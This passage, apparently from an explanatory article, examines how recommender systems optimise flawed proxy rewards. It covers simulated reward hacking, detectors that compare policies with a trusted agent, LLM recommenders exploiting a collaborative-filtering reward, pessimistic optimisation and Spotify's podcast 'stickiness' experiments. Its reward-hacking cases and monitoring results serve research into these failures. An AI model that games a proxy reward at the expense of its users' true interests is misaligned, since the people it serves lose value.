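Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true goal. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because the researchers took the cost to a poorer patient as the true reward, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it counts as a failure because the true reward also included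 political cost. The traffic cases are clearer evidence, since few people would dispute that a car should eventually leave the ramp.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. For a recommender, this suggests that a large change in what the system shows is a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that the change is bad.

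### A longer horizon with the same reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not by itself fix a short-sighted proxy, because the rewards it adds up over time are still the ones the designer supplies. Over 60 days, recommending song X every day gives a total reward of 120 and a total value of 120, while recommending song Y gives a total reward of 180 and a total value of −60. The RL system chooses Y, as the bandit did, and the total harm is 60 times as large.

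RL does help when the harm drives users away, because a user who has left produces no more rewards. Suppose a listener has a 95% chance of coming back the next day after song X and an 80% chance after song Y. The expected total reward is 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 for X and 3/(1 − 0.80) = 15 for Y, so RL correctly chooses X, while the bandit still chooses Y. But if more than 92.5% of listeners come back after Y, RL chooses Y too. At 94%, for example, Y's total reward is 3/0.06 = 50, even though its total value is about −17.

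Optimising over a longer horizon corrects for harm that reduces future reward. But users' regret doesn't affect the total reward if they keep using the service. Over many steps, an RL system can also increase its reward by changing what its users like.

Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, give a mathematical condition that a proxy must meet for this kind of system. Their recommender narrows the candidates before it chooses one, adjusting the cut-off as it goes to control how often it discards every item on a proxy list of good choices. Controlling that rate limits the loss of long-run reward only if differences in the proxy score match differences in true long-run value up to a scale factor and a bounded error. The error can recur at every step, so the limit on the total loss grows with the length of the session. "True long-run value" here still means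 the sum of whatever reward the designer chose.

### When the reward comes from another model

The rewards in the examples so far were recorded outcomes, but recommenders can also learn from a reward that another model predicts. Spotify's researchers, for instance, predict a podcast's "clickiness" (the chance that a user starts listening) and "stickiness" (the number of later days the user returns to it). A learned reward model can rate items that the user has never seen, but it adds its own prediction errors to the flaws of the outcome it predicts.

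This problem is well documented in recommenders built on language models. These systems take the list of items a user has chosen and predict the next one by generating its identifier. A simple way to improve them through RL is to give a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the user's actual next choice and 0 otherwise. The catalogue has thousands of items, so most predictions get 0, and a close but wrong prediction gets the same reward as an absurd one.

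To get finer rewards, developers have turned to collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from the behaviour of many other people. A collaborative-filtering model scores each item for the user, and that score becomes the reward. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. The developers of MiniOneRec, an open-source recommender, found that accuracy fell with this reward and suspected reward hacking. In ReRe, another 2025 project, the collaborative reward rose during training while accuracy fell. Both projects settled on rewards for exact matches, combined with penalties that depend on how highly the model ranks its wrong guesses.

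Li and colleagues looked for the part of the score that leads to worse recommendations. They used two Amazon review datasets, Beauty (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and Sports (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). They first trained a small language model to predict the next item from a user's history, then trained it further with RL, using scores from a fixed collaborative-filtering model. They also compared two kinds of identifier: Semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes based on an item's description, and Atomic IDs, which give each item its own single code.

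Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the hit rate, the share of test users whose actual next item was among the top ten recommendations. They measured variety by counting the different items that were the top recommendation for at least one user. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the count fell from 1,317 before RL to 837 after it, while the hit rate barely changed, from 0.0851 to 0.0843. On Sports, both fell, the count from 840 to 169 and the hit rate from 0.0473 to 0.0418. With Atomic IDs, the counts fell by 37% on Beauty and 64% on Sports. Li and colleagues call a fall of at least 30% exposure collapse.

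Although the overall hit rate on Beauty held steady, the hit rate for users whose next item was moderately popular fell by about 9% on Beauty and 56% on Sports with Semantic IDs. A team that tracked only the overall hit rate on Beauty would have missed both this loss and the fall in variety.

The collapse happened because the language model maximised the score incompletely, learning one part of it much more readily than the rest. RL itself was not the cause, since training on random rewards left the counts almost unchanged. The collaborative-filtering model's rankings were also personalised. When it ranked the Beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items first, and a language model that maximised the score perfectly would have made the same choices.

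The two examples of dilution and reversal assume that the system finds the highest reward, so neither fully describes this case. The imperfect scores also contributed. When the collaborative-filtering model ranked items directly, its hit rate on Beauty was 0.0695, lower than that of the language model it was supposed to improve.

### Subtracting the average

The analysis divides each score into two parts:

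$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i)$$

Here m(i) is item i's average score over a large sample of users' histories, and ε(u,i) is how far user u's score for the item is above or below that average. Only ε(u,i) depends on the user. Li and colleagues trained separate models on m(i) and ε(u,i). On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the model trained on m(i) ranked 32 different items first, and the model trained on ε(u,i) ranked 1,830 different items first.

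A likely explanation is the training method. For each user, the model generates 16 candidates, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. An item with a high average score scores higher than the other candidates for almost every user, so the updates for different users push the model in the same direction. The personal part of the score favours different items for different users and is harder to learn. The experiments show that the average contributes to the collapse, but they don't measure how much.

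The first remedy is therefore to subtract each item's average score. In an invented example, a bestselling moisturiser averages 8 and a beard oil averages 3, but for one user they score 8 and 6. The original reward favours the moisturiser. After the subtraction, the moisturiser's reward is 0 and the beard oil's is 3, so training favours the beard oil. A second remedy also divides by the spread of each item's scores, so that items with widely varying scores don't dominate.

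| Reward (Semantic IDs) | Beauty: first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Item average only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| Score minus average, divided by spread | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |
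| Exact match, with ranking penalties | 1,659 | 0.0876 | 788 | 0.0495 |

Subtracting the average can also demote an item that suits the user. In the example, the user's own score was higher for the moisturiser, and an item can have a high average because it suits most people. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, subtracting the average lowered the hit rate from 0.0843 to 0.0813, or about 47 fewer hits among the 15,750 test users. The drop was statistically significant in each of three training runs. In the other three settings, subtracting the average raised the hit rate slightly.

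Subtracting only half of the average worked better on Beauty, giving 1,349 first-ranked items and a hit rate of 0.0850, almost exactly the figures from before RL. It helped less on Sports, where the count recovered only from 169 to 364. Estimating the averages takes few user histories, since 500 gave nearly the same result as 16,000.

The corrections repair the damage from the collaborative reward, but the results give little reason to use that reward at all. With Semantic IDs, both corrected versions were less accurate than the model before RL. The exact-match reward improved on the pre-RL model in all four settings, and it was more accurate than either corrected reward in three of them. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because exact-match training used a higher learning rate with Semantic IDs. The rates were equal with Atomic IDs, where the exact-match reward also produced more variety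 than either correction.

The loss of variety looks robust. The counts fell by more than 30% with each of four types of collaborative-filtering model, and by about 23% and 41% with two other language models. With Atomic IDs, a higher learning rate made the drop larger. But all these tests used past reviews, so they show what the systems would recommend, not how people would respond over months.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

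The correction works because the researchers knew which part of the score to remove. A more general approach is to assume that the proxy is wrong in an unknown way and limit the damage, usually by penalising a new policy for moving away from the old one. When Li and colleagues tried a version of this, making the penalty ten times as strong changed the number of first-ranked items by at most about 23. But they started from a very weak penalty, so a much stronger one might still have worked.

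Liu and colleagues propose a more pessimistic method. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the old policy, and they look for the policy that does best when the true reward is the least favourable of these. The problem reduces to a single formula, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[p]-\sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[p]^{2}}$$

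Here p is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old policy π₀. The first term counts a gain in the proxy only in proportion to ρ. The second is a penalty based on χ², which measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old policy's. This measure uses the same ratios of new to old probabilities that make off-policy estimates unstable.

Suppose the old policy plays four songs equally often. Songs 1 and 2 have a proxy of +1, songs 3 and 4 have a proxy of −1, and ρ is 0.4. Always playing song 1 and alternating between songs 1 and 2 both give an average proxy of +1, so an ordinary recommender does not favour either policy.

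For the alternating policy, χ² is 1 and the penalty is zero, so the policy is certain to improve the true reward by 0.4. For the policy that plays only song 1, χ² is 3 and the formula gives 0.4 − 0.92 × √2, or about −0.9. In the worst case, song 1 is bad despite its good proxy and song 2 is truly good. Playing only song 1 is sure to improve the true reward only if ρ is above 0.82. The pessimistic method therefore spreads its choices over songs with equally good proxies, which should also counter exposure collapse, although Liu and colleagues did not test it on a recommender.

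They tested it on five tasks, most of them from Pan and colleagues: traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment, a toy world in which an agent waters tomatoes, and the training of a language model. They mainly compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises distance from the old policy. In the table, 0 is the old policy's performance, and the unit is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy.

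| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, pessimistic method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The epidemic results are the best argument for the pessimistic method. ORPO ended up below the old policy, which is reward hacking by the narrow definition, and the pessimistic method avoided this. On three of the five tasks, though, the pessimistic method had a lower true reward than ORPO. Its better worst-case results are less impressive than they look, because it trains for the worst case. They are also all negative, so the method could not guarantee an improvement on the old policy on any of these tasks.

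A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst case became positive for traffic (0.20) and the epidemic (0.65). It turned slightly negative again when the true reward could depend on features missing from training. For a music service, the known features might be streams, saves and return visits, and the guarantee would fail if people cared about something else.

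The method also needs a value for the correlation ρ, which nobody can calculate without observing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. On the tomato task, the old policy's true reward was 5.96 in the original units. The pessimistic method reached 8.24 with ρ set to 0.4 and stayed above 6.6 for settings from 0.2 to 0.6, but it dropped to 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.7, far worse than keeping the old policy. A platform could estimate ρ from long-run outcomes in past data, but the estimate would suffer from the same noise and delay that led the platform to use a proxy.

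New releases are also a problem for recommenders, because the guarantee covers only choices that the old policy sometimes made. If it never played a song, the data place no limit on how bad the song's true reward could be. Occasional random plays bring the song within the guarantee, but the penalty can still be large. If the old policy played the song once in 1,000 times, a policy that always plays it has a χ² of 999, and with ρ at 0.4 the penalty can be as large as 29 standard deviations. A pessimistic recommender would therefore introduce new songs slowly, by raising their share a little, collecting outcomes and treating the new policy as the old one for the next increase.

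## What happened when Spotify rewarded lasting listening instead of the first listen?

Pessimism limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't fix it. Maystre and colleagues changed the reward itself for some of Spotify's podcast recommendations. The existing system chose the show the user was most likely to start playing. The new one chose the show whose recommendation would lead, on average, to the most days of listening over the next two months.

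The change rests on a hypothesis from Maystre and colleagues that recommendations matter in the long run largely because they help people form habits with particular items, such as a podcast that someone plays whenever a new episode comes out, or a playlist that becomes part of her morning. Together, these habits make up much of her long-term use of the app. If that is right, the platform can judge a podcast recommendation by tracking her listening to that one show, instead of everything she does for 60 days.

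Podcasts suit the hypothesis well because new episodes keep coming and tend to share a host, a style and a subject. A song offers less to return to. Maystre and colleagues suggest that people may still become attached to creators or genres in a similar way, but their experiments cover only podcasts.

The new reward can improve recommendations only if the shows people are most likely to try often differ from the ones they stick with. If every show were equally habit-forming, ranking by first listens or by lasting listening would give the same order.

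### From one recommendation to a score

Suppose a show earns one point for each day a user plays it, and the user's long-run value is the sum of points over all shows and days. A recommendation's score, which RL researchers call its Q-value, is the expected total if the app makes that recommendation now and changes nothing else.

Maystre and colleagues first assume that recommending show *a* changes only how much the user listens to show *a*. Her listening to every other show is then the same whichever show the app picks, apart from the effect of recommending that other show. This gives

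$$Q(a)=b+D_1-D_0$$

where D₁ is the expected number of days she will play show *a* if the app recommends it today, D₀ is the number if it does not, and b is her expected total with no help from this recommendation. Since b is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect the ranking.

Next they assume that the recommendation affects her later listening to the show only through whether she plays it today. Let p₁ be the chance that she plays it today with the recommendation and p₀ the chance without it. Let V₁ be the number of later days on which she will play the show if she plays it today, and V₀ the number if she doesn't. Then

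$$D_1=p_1(1+V_1)+(1-p_1)V_0, \qquad D_0=p_0(1+V_1)+(1-p_0)V_0$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$Q(a)-b=(p_1-p_0)\times\big[(1+V_1)-V_0\big]$$

The first factor is how much the recommendation changes the chance that the user listens. The second is how much listening changes the user's number of active days, including today. Listening that would have happened anyway cancels out of both factors, so the recommendation gets no credit for it.

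For shows that the user has never played, two of the four numbers are close to zero. A catalogue of podcasts is so large that she is unlikely to find this particular show on her own today, or to make a habit of it later without having tried it now. Spotify checked the first of these points with a holdback group, for whom the system selected shows in the usual way but never displayed them. These users were about ten times less likely to discover the selected show than users who saw the recommendation. With p₀ and V₀ set to zero, the score becomes

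$$\text{score}=\underbrace{p_1}_{\text{clickiness}}\times\big(1+\underbrace{V_1}_{\text{stickiness}}\big)$$

The old system already estimated clickiness, and stickiness was the new part. Here is an invented example:

| | Show A | Show B |
|---|---|---|
| Clickiness | 20% | 12% |
| Stickiness | 1 day | 6 days |
| Score | 0.20 × (1 + 1) = 0.40 | 0.12 × (1 + 6) = 0.84 |
| First listens per 1,000 impressions | 200 | 120 |
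| Active days per 1,000 impressions | 400 | 840 |

The old reward picks show A and the new one picks show B. Per 1,000 impressions, switching from A to B loses 80 first listens and gains 440 active days. Show B stays ahead as long as its stickiness is above about 2.3 days. Clickiness still matters, because a show with 15 return days that only 2% of people would start scores 0.32, less than either A or B.

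Setting p₀ to zero is a good approximation for an obscure show but a worse one for a famous show. If 20% of users would start a famous show when it is recommended and 10% would start it anyway, the short formula gives the recommendation about twice the credit it deserves. This error matters only because it is larger for famous shows, since a uniform overstatement would leave the ranking unchanged.

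Counting days also favours shows that publish often. Someone who plays every episode of a weekly show on the day it appears returns on about 8 of the next 59 days, unless she also plays old episodes. Someone who plays a daily show one day in five returns on about 12. The daily show therefore has the higher stickiness, though the weekly show may well matter more to its listener. A day with two minutes of listening also counts the same as a day with two hours, so the new reward keeps some of the crudeness of the 30-second stream.

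### How the team estimated stickiness

Spotify already had a model for clickiness, a neural network that predicts whether a user will click on a show and listen. Its inputs are a description of the user's tastes, a description of the show, and the context, such as the time of day. Maystre and colleagues kept this model unchanged and added a separate one for stickiness.

For each show, they collected the users who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier. For each of those users they recorded two things: a list of numbers, u, that described her tastes when she first played the show, and the number of the following 59 days on which she came back to it, R. They then looked for the list of weights θ that predicts R best for that show:

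$$\theta_a=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(u,R)}\big(\theta^{\top}u-R\big)^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression. Suppose, for simplicity, that two numbers describe a user's tastes, one for true crime and one for comedy, and that the fit for some show gives them weights of 9 and 1. The predicted stickiness is then 9 days for a pure true-crime fan, with tastes (1, 0), and 1 day for a pure comedy fan, with tastes (0, 1). For shows with few past listeners, the fit also pulls the weights towards a typical value, so that a few enthusiasts don't make the predicted stickiness much too high.

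The team chose 60 days because that is long enough for a listening habit to appear and short enough to measure in an experiment. The theory behind the score uses a discount factor, but the team dropped it and counted every day in the window equally.

The method is easy to train. The descriptions of users come from an existing system and stay fixed, so each show needs only its own small regression. That regression can also use discoveries from anywhere in the app over a long period, while the clickiness model has to learn from recommendations in one place.

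The division also suits Spotify's separate teams, because each keeps its own model of what users will click in its part of the app, while one central team supplies stickiness estimates to all of them. But stickiness depends on how often the rest of the app reminds people of a show. If the home page no longer showed people their recent discoveries, the stored estimates would be too high until the central team refitted them.

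### The banner test

The first A/B test used the banner on Spotify's home screen, which promotes one show at a time. For each of twelve markets, editors picked between 3 and 74 shows that were original and exclusive to Spotify. During one week, each user in the test received one recommendation, for a show from her market's list that she had never played. Maystre and colleagues then tracked her listening to that show for 60 days.

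They assigned users at random to four groups. The control group got the show with the highest clickiness, and the main treatment group got the show with the highest score. The other two groups got shows chosen by simpler formulas. One formula used the same stickiness for every user, and the other used the square root of that number, which reduces its influence.

For about 37% of users, all four methods picked the same show, partly because some of the lists were so short. Among the other 63%, the main treatment had these effects compared with the control group:

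| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| First streams of the recommended show (at least 30 seconds) | Fell |
| Days active with the show over 60 days | +32% |
| Minutes with the show over 60 days | +81% |

Spotify would have rejected the new method if it had judged the test by the 30-second stream (first row).

We would expect a score that predicts active days to increase them. The rise in minutes is better evidence, because minutes were not part of the score. Dividing 1.81 by 1.32 gives about 1.37, so users listened for roughly 37% longer per active day. If the system had been finding shows that people opened often but soon left, minutes per active day would have fallen.

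Median minutes rose by more than 80%, close to the 81% rise in the average, so the new method created many more moderately engaged listeners rather than a few who listened for hundreds of hours. The median presumably covers only people who listened at all, since most people who see a banner ignore it.

The 81% rise applies only to users whose recommendation could differ. If the other 37% listened to their recommended shows about as much, the rise across everyone in the test was closer to 51%.

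### The shelf test

The first test changed a banner that appeared once, a small part of a user's two months on Spotify. The second ran for nine weeks on a whole shelf, "Shows you might like". The shelf appeared in a fixed position near the top of the home screen every time a user opened that screen. It held up to 20 shows, two of which were visible without scrolling. An existing model narrowed tens of thousands of eligible podcasts to about a hundred for each user, and the test changed only the order of those hundred.

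This time Maystre and colleagues measured podcast listening across the whole app. Compared with ranking by clickiness, ranking by the new score had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| All podcast minutes in the eighth week | +1.7% |
| Minutes with shows discovered during the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery in the first six weeks | +5.4% |

A discovery counted as lasting if the user played the show on at least three separate days and for at least two hours in total. It could come from anywhere in the app, not only from the shelf.

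These numbers are much smaller than 81% mostly because the percentages are measured against different totals. Suppose a banner in the control group leads to an average of 2 minutes with the recommended show over 60 days, because most people ignore it. An increase of 81% is then 1.62 minutes. If the same people play 600 minutes of podcasts in that time, the gain is 0.27% of their total. In the real shelf test, many recommendations over many weeks added up to a larger share, but the total still included shows people had been playing for years and shows they found through search or a friend.

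The 6.2% falls in between because it excludes old favourites but still includes discoveries that didn't come from the shelf. Reordering one shelf raised total podcast listening by 1.7%, which is a large effect by the standards of this field. By comparison, the Home mix that Feijer and colleagues tested raised total minutes by 1.28%.

The effect on total podcast minutes also took many weeks to develop, because a discovery in the first week keeps adding listening in later weeks. A two-week test would have seriously understated it. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a later 21-day test in which a language model suggested extra candidates for the home screen. Streams outside users' habits rose by 5.4%, and those of shows new to the user rose by 14.3%. These are good results for discovery, but three weeks is too short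 to tell how many of the new shows became habits.

In both tests, Maystre and colleagues measured only how much people listened to podcasts. They did not ask users whether they were glad to have found the shows, and inferred long-term satisfaction from users' choice to return. The extra podcast minutes may also have partly replaced music listening. The three measures in the shelf test don't cover music or whether people kept their subscriptions.

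Spotify also ran the tests itself. All three authors worked there, Russo while also at Columbia University, and outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on Spotify's users. Russo lists the paper on his *Research* page as a working paper under major revision at *Management Science*. Spotify now uses the method in several parts of the app, which is the best sign that the company trusts it.

### Would the habits last without the recommendations?

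In the shelf test, the shelf was still on the screen in the eighth week, so some of the 1.7% may have come from fresh recommendations rather than from habits formed earlier.

An older Spotify experiment gives some reason to worry about this. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analysed a two-week test from spring 2019 with 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. Both groups had a "Podcasts to Try" shelf near the top of the home screen. One group's shelf held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the user's age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts, mainly based on the user's music listening.

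The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.90% and the number of people who played any podcast by 36.33%. After the test ended, the difference between the groups shrank quickly and, for some measures, disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a platform has to keep personalising its recommendations for the gains to last.

This result is evidence against the habit hypothesis, but three problems weaken it. The neural network predicted which podcasts a user would follow in the app, not which ones they would keep playing, so it may have had the same fault that Maystre and colleagues set out to fix. The control group also received podcast recommendations, so if both groups formed habits at similar rates, the difference between them would disappear even though the habits remained. The number of podcasts on users' home screens also varied a lot in the months after the test,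 which makes the later figures hard to interpret.

The banner test is more direct. Each user got one recommendation from the new system, and the gain was in how much she listened to that show over the next 60 days. Other parts of the app could have reminded her of the show during that time, so even this result doesn't show that the habit would last without reminders. That hardly matters for Spotify's purposes, because the reminders are part of the app.

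### Do the assumptions hold?

The score depends on the assumption that a recommendation doesn't indirectly affect listening to other shows. Taken literally, this is false, because people have limited time to listen. If a commuter replaces one podcast with another, and the new show gains 20 active days while the old one loses 20, the score counts only the gain.

We can't tell from the banner test how serious this is, because its main results cover only the recommended show, and total podcast listening over 60 days was too noisy to separate the two policies. The shelf test is more useful because total podcast minutes rose, whereas complete displacement would have left them unchanged.

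Some of the extra listening may still have replaced listening to other podcasts. How much depends on the share of all podcast minutes that went to shows discovered during the test, which neither figure provides. If that share was 27%, a 6.2% rise in listening to those shows would raise the total by about 1.7%, which is what the test found, with no displacement. If the share was 40%, the total should have risen by about 2.5%, so nearly a third of the gain replaced listening to other podcasts. These estimates are rough because the two measurements cover different weeks.

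Indirect effects can also be positive. In the 2019 experiment, the personalised shelf raised podcast streams from the home screen by 55.75% and streams from other parts of the app by 10.47%. Some of the additional streams elsewhere in the app may have come from people searching for a recommended show to play it again, which the new score would count, and others from people exploring podcasts more widely, which it would miss.

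A third kind of indirect effect is on variety. Among people who played podcasts in that experiment, the personalised group's listening was 11.51% less varied by category, as measured by entropy, which is zero when all of a user's streams fall in one category and rises as they spread out. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier research on Spotify data in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. That research was observational, so variety may not be what kept them. But if it was, a system that builds one strong habit at a time could do harm that isn't reflected in any show's stickiness.

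The other main assumption is that people who discover a show through a recommendation go on to behave like people with the same tastes who discover it in other ways. This is a form of surrogacy, the assumption that an action affects a later outcome only through an earlier one. It may not hold here, because someone who searches for a show by name already wants to hear it, while someone who taps a banner may only be curious. The stickiness model learned from both kinds of listener, so it could easily have overestimated how often the curious ones would return.

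Maystre and colleagues tested this by checking the model's calibration, or how closely its predictions match observed outcomes. If the model predicts an average of 6 return days for a group of users, the group should average about 6. In the banner test, the match was almost perfect.

I find this the most reassuring result in the paper because it could easily have failed, but it has limits. The shows were a short list of Spotify exclusives that editors had picked, and the match may be worse for tens of thousands of ordinary podcasts. Exclusivity also helps the measurement, since a listener can't continue the show in another app, where Spotify couldn't track her. And calibration doesn't measure displacement. The model can correctly predict how often a commuter returns to a new podcast even if she dropped another one for it.

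### Shows the listener already knows

Maystre and colleagues could ignore listening that would have happened anyway for new shows, but it is the main problem for familiar ones. For example, a user might play a news podcast almost every morning but have gone weeks without playing a history podcast she used to love.

| | News podcast | History podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening today with the recommendation | 92% | 12% |
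| Chance without it | 90% | 2% |
| Change in the chance | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Active days if she listens today (including today) | 51 | 9 |
| Active days if she doesn't | 49.5 | 1 |
| Change in active days | 1.5 | 8 |
| Score | 0.03 | 0.80 |

A system that rewards streams recommends the news podcast every morning and earns a reward nearly every time, although the recommendation changes almost nothing. The full formula scores the history podcast higher, because a reminder might restart the habit. Even the short formula for new shows would get this wrong, scoring the news podcast at 0.92 × 51, or about 47, and the history podcast at 0.12 × 9, or about 1.

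The full formula requires a summary of the user's history with each show, which Maystre and colleagues call the content-relationship state. It records how recently and how often the user has listened, and the system updates it every day.

The researchers tested the idea on past data for three podcasts, grouping users by how often they had played a show in the previous two weeks and in the two weeks before that. Recent listeners were the most likely to play a show today, but many of them would have done so without a recommendation. The estimated benefit of a recommendation was often highest for people who had been listening less, though it varied between shows. The first podcast was the most valuable of the three to recommend to people who had never played it, while the third was more valuable for people who had played it a lot and then stopped.

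The immediate effect of a recommendation was again a poor guide to its long-run effect. For anyone who had been listening heavily in recent days, the third podcast looked like the best choice by far when the estimates counted only the change in that day's listening, but not always when they included later listening too.

All of this is offline analysis, and Maystre and colleagues say that no A/B test has confirmed it. The calculation assumes that whether a user plays a show from the recommendation is independent of whether she would have played it on her own that day, which seems doubtful to me for regular listeners. Suppose she has a 90% chance of playing the news podcast anyway and a 50% chance of tapping a recommendation for it. Under the assumption, the recommendation raises her chance of listening to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, a gain of 5 percentage points. But if she taps it only as a shortcut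 on days when she was going to play the podcast anyway, the gain is zero. Maystre and colleagues think the assumption is plausible if tapping depends mostly on whether the user notices the recommendation.

The team also had a practical reason to start with new shows. A system for recommending familiar shows needs data as recent as that morning's listening, which takes a lot of computing in near real time, and it is of little use to people who have played few podcasts. After the discovery tests succeeded, the team focused on extending that approach.

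### Where the 120,000-fold saving comes from

Maystre and colleagues claim that their modelling reduces the data needed to compare recommendations by a factor of as much as 120,000. They calculated this from the banner test, treating the old and new policies as two options whose long-run value they wanted to estimate. They compared three ways of estimating it:

| Method | What it averages |
|---|---|
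| Whole app | Each user's total podcast minutes over 60 days |
| One show | Each user's minutes with the recommended show over 60 days |
| Two parts | The share of users who start the show, multiplied by the average later minutes of a separate set of people who started it |

The whole-app method counts every podcast a user plays, and almost all of that listening is unrelated to the recommendation. Following one show removes that noise, but the minutes still vary widely because most users never start the show and count as zero, while a few play it for many hours. The two-part method deals with this by taking the later minutes from other records. The calculation used records covering 7,000 listeners, the median number of past discoveries per show in the data the team had used to estimate stickiness in the banner test.

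The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, was more than 350 times as large for the whole-app method as for the two-part method. The number of users a comparison needs grows with the square of the standard error, so the whole-app method would need about 122,500 (350²) times as many users. A reduction of that size would take the invented comparison from 16 million users in each group to about 131.

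The arithmetic is right, but the saving comes largely from assuming that recommendations have no indirect effects and that people behave the same way however they find a show. The three methods estimate the same quantity only if both assumptions hold, and the whole-app method needs neither. If a new show displaces an old one, the whole-app method will detect the loss, given enough data. The other two can't detect it with any amount of data, because they reduce noise mostly by leaving out listening to other shows, which is where any displacement would appear.

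The factor of 120,000 also covers only the random recommendations, not the 7,000 past listeners. Adding recommendations does not reduce an error in the average from those listeners, so beyond some point it stops helping. The calculation also compares two policies by average minutes of listening across all users, while the real system ranks individual shows for individual people by days of listening.

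The method was still worth using. Spotify could not have built the system on whole-app estimates, and total podcast listening later rose in the shelf test, a gain that the assumptions alone could not have guaranteed. But the method needs past listeners with complete 60-day records, and Zhang and colleagues studied new releases, which have none.

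## How can a system learn from a 60-day reward without waiting 60 days?

Spotify's stickiness model has no complete outcomes for new releases, so it gives them all the same default value. Their order relative to each other then depends only on clickiness, so the system is again promoting the new shows people are most likely to start.

The system can use a faster reward, such as whether a listener returns to a show the day after discovering it. This signal is available almost at once and seems closer to a habit than a 30-second stream does, but it undervalues a weekly show whose listeners come back after seven days. The alternative is to recommend new shows more or less blindly for two months and then learn from the complete outcomes.

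The same choice comes up outside music. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) study push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. The outcome the company wants arrives weeks after the message. In a simulation, they built a fast proxy that gave the worst message the largest boost. The proxy still had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across users, but a policy that maximised it settled on the worst message and did 50% worse than choosing at random.

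Zhang and colleagues keep the 60-day reward as the target and forecast it from whatever part of it has already arrived. Ten days after a listener discovers a show, for example, the system can forecast her 60-day total from the ten days on record. They use the term "progressive feedback" for evidence about a delayed reward that arrives bit by bit before the reward is complete.

### What the first week reveals

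The method works only if early listening predicts later listening. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *Impatient Bandits*, checked this on Spotify records of 400 podcasts, half first published in late 2021 and half in early 2022. The records contain 8.77 million traces, each a day-by-day list of whether a listener played a show after discovering it.

The median show brought its listeners back on 3.4 days, and the middle half of shows ranged from 2.6 to 4.6 days. Shows varied much more within categories than between them, so a label such as "true crime" is little help in predicting whether listeners will keep returning to a new show.

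With enough listeners, the first eight days of traces would explain 50% of the variation in stickiness between shows, compared with only about 14% if every day carried the same amount of separate information. A month would explain 95%. The early days explain so much partly because people listen most then, so more of the variation falls there. The rest of the effect comes from correlation between days, since a show that brings back unusually many people in its first week tends to do so in later weeks too.

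### Updating the forecast every day

The method starts by learning three things from past shows:

- the average trace of a typical show, μ, which is a list of return rates for each day
- how shows differ from that average, and how their differences on one day go with differences on another, Σ
- how individual listeners vary around the average for their show, V

For a new show, the average trace is unknown. The system starts with a Gaussian belief about it, which is a best guess for each day (μ) together with the uncertainty and the links between days (Σ). When the first ℓ days of a listener's trace y are available, the system updates the belief with the standard formulas for Gaussian variables:

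$$K=\Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}$$

$$\mu'=\mu+K\,(y_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell}),\qquad \Sigma'=\Sigma-K\,\Sigma_{1:\ell,\cdot}$$

The term in brackets is the gap between what listeners did and what the system predicted. K determines how far that gap moves the estimate for every day, including days that no listener has reached yet. (The 2023 version of the paper prints a plus sign in the last formula, which would make uncertainty grow with more data.) Each listener contributes data for the days since they discovered the show, whether that is one day or three weeks.

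This example uses a two-day reward and invented numbers. On average, 30% of a past show's listeners returned on the first day after discovering it, and 20% returned on the second. Across shows, both rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their correlation is 0.8. A new show gets 84 listeners, so a return rate measured from them has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. For simplicity, a listener's returns on the two days are related only through the quality of the show.

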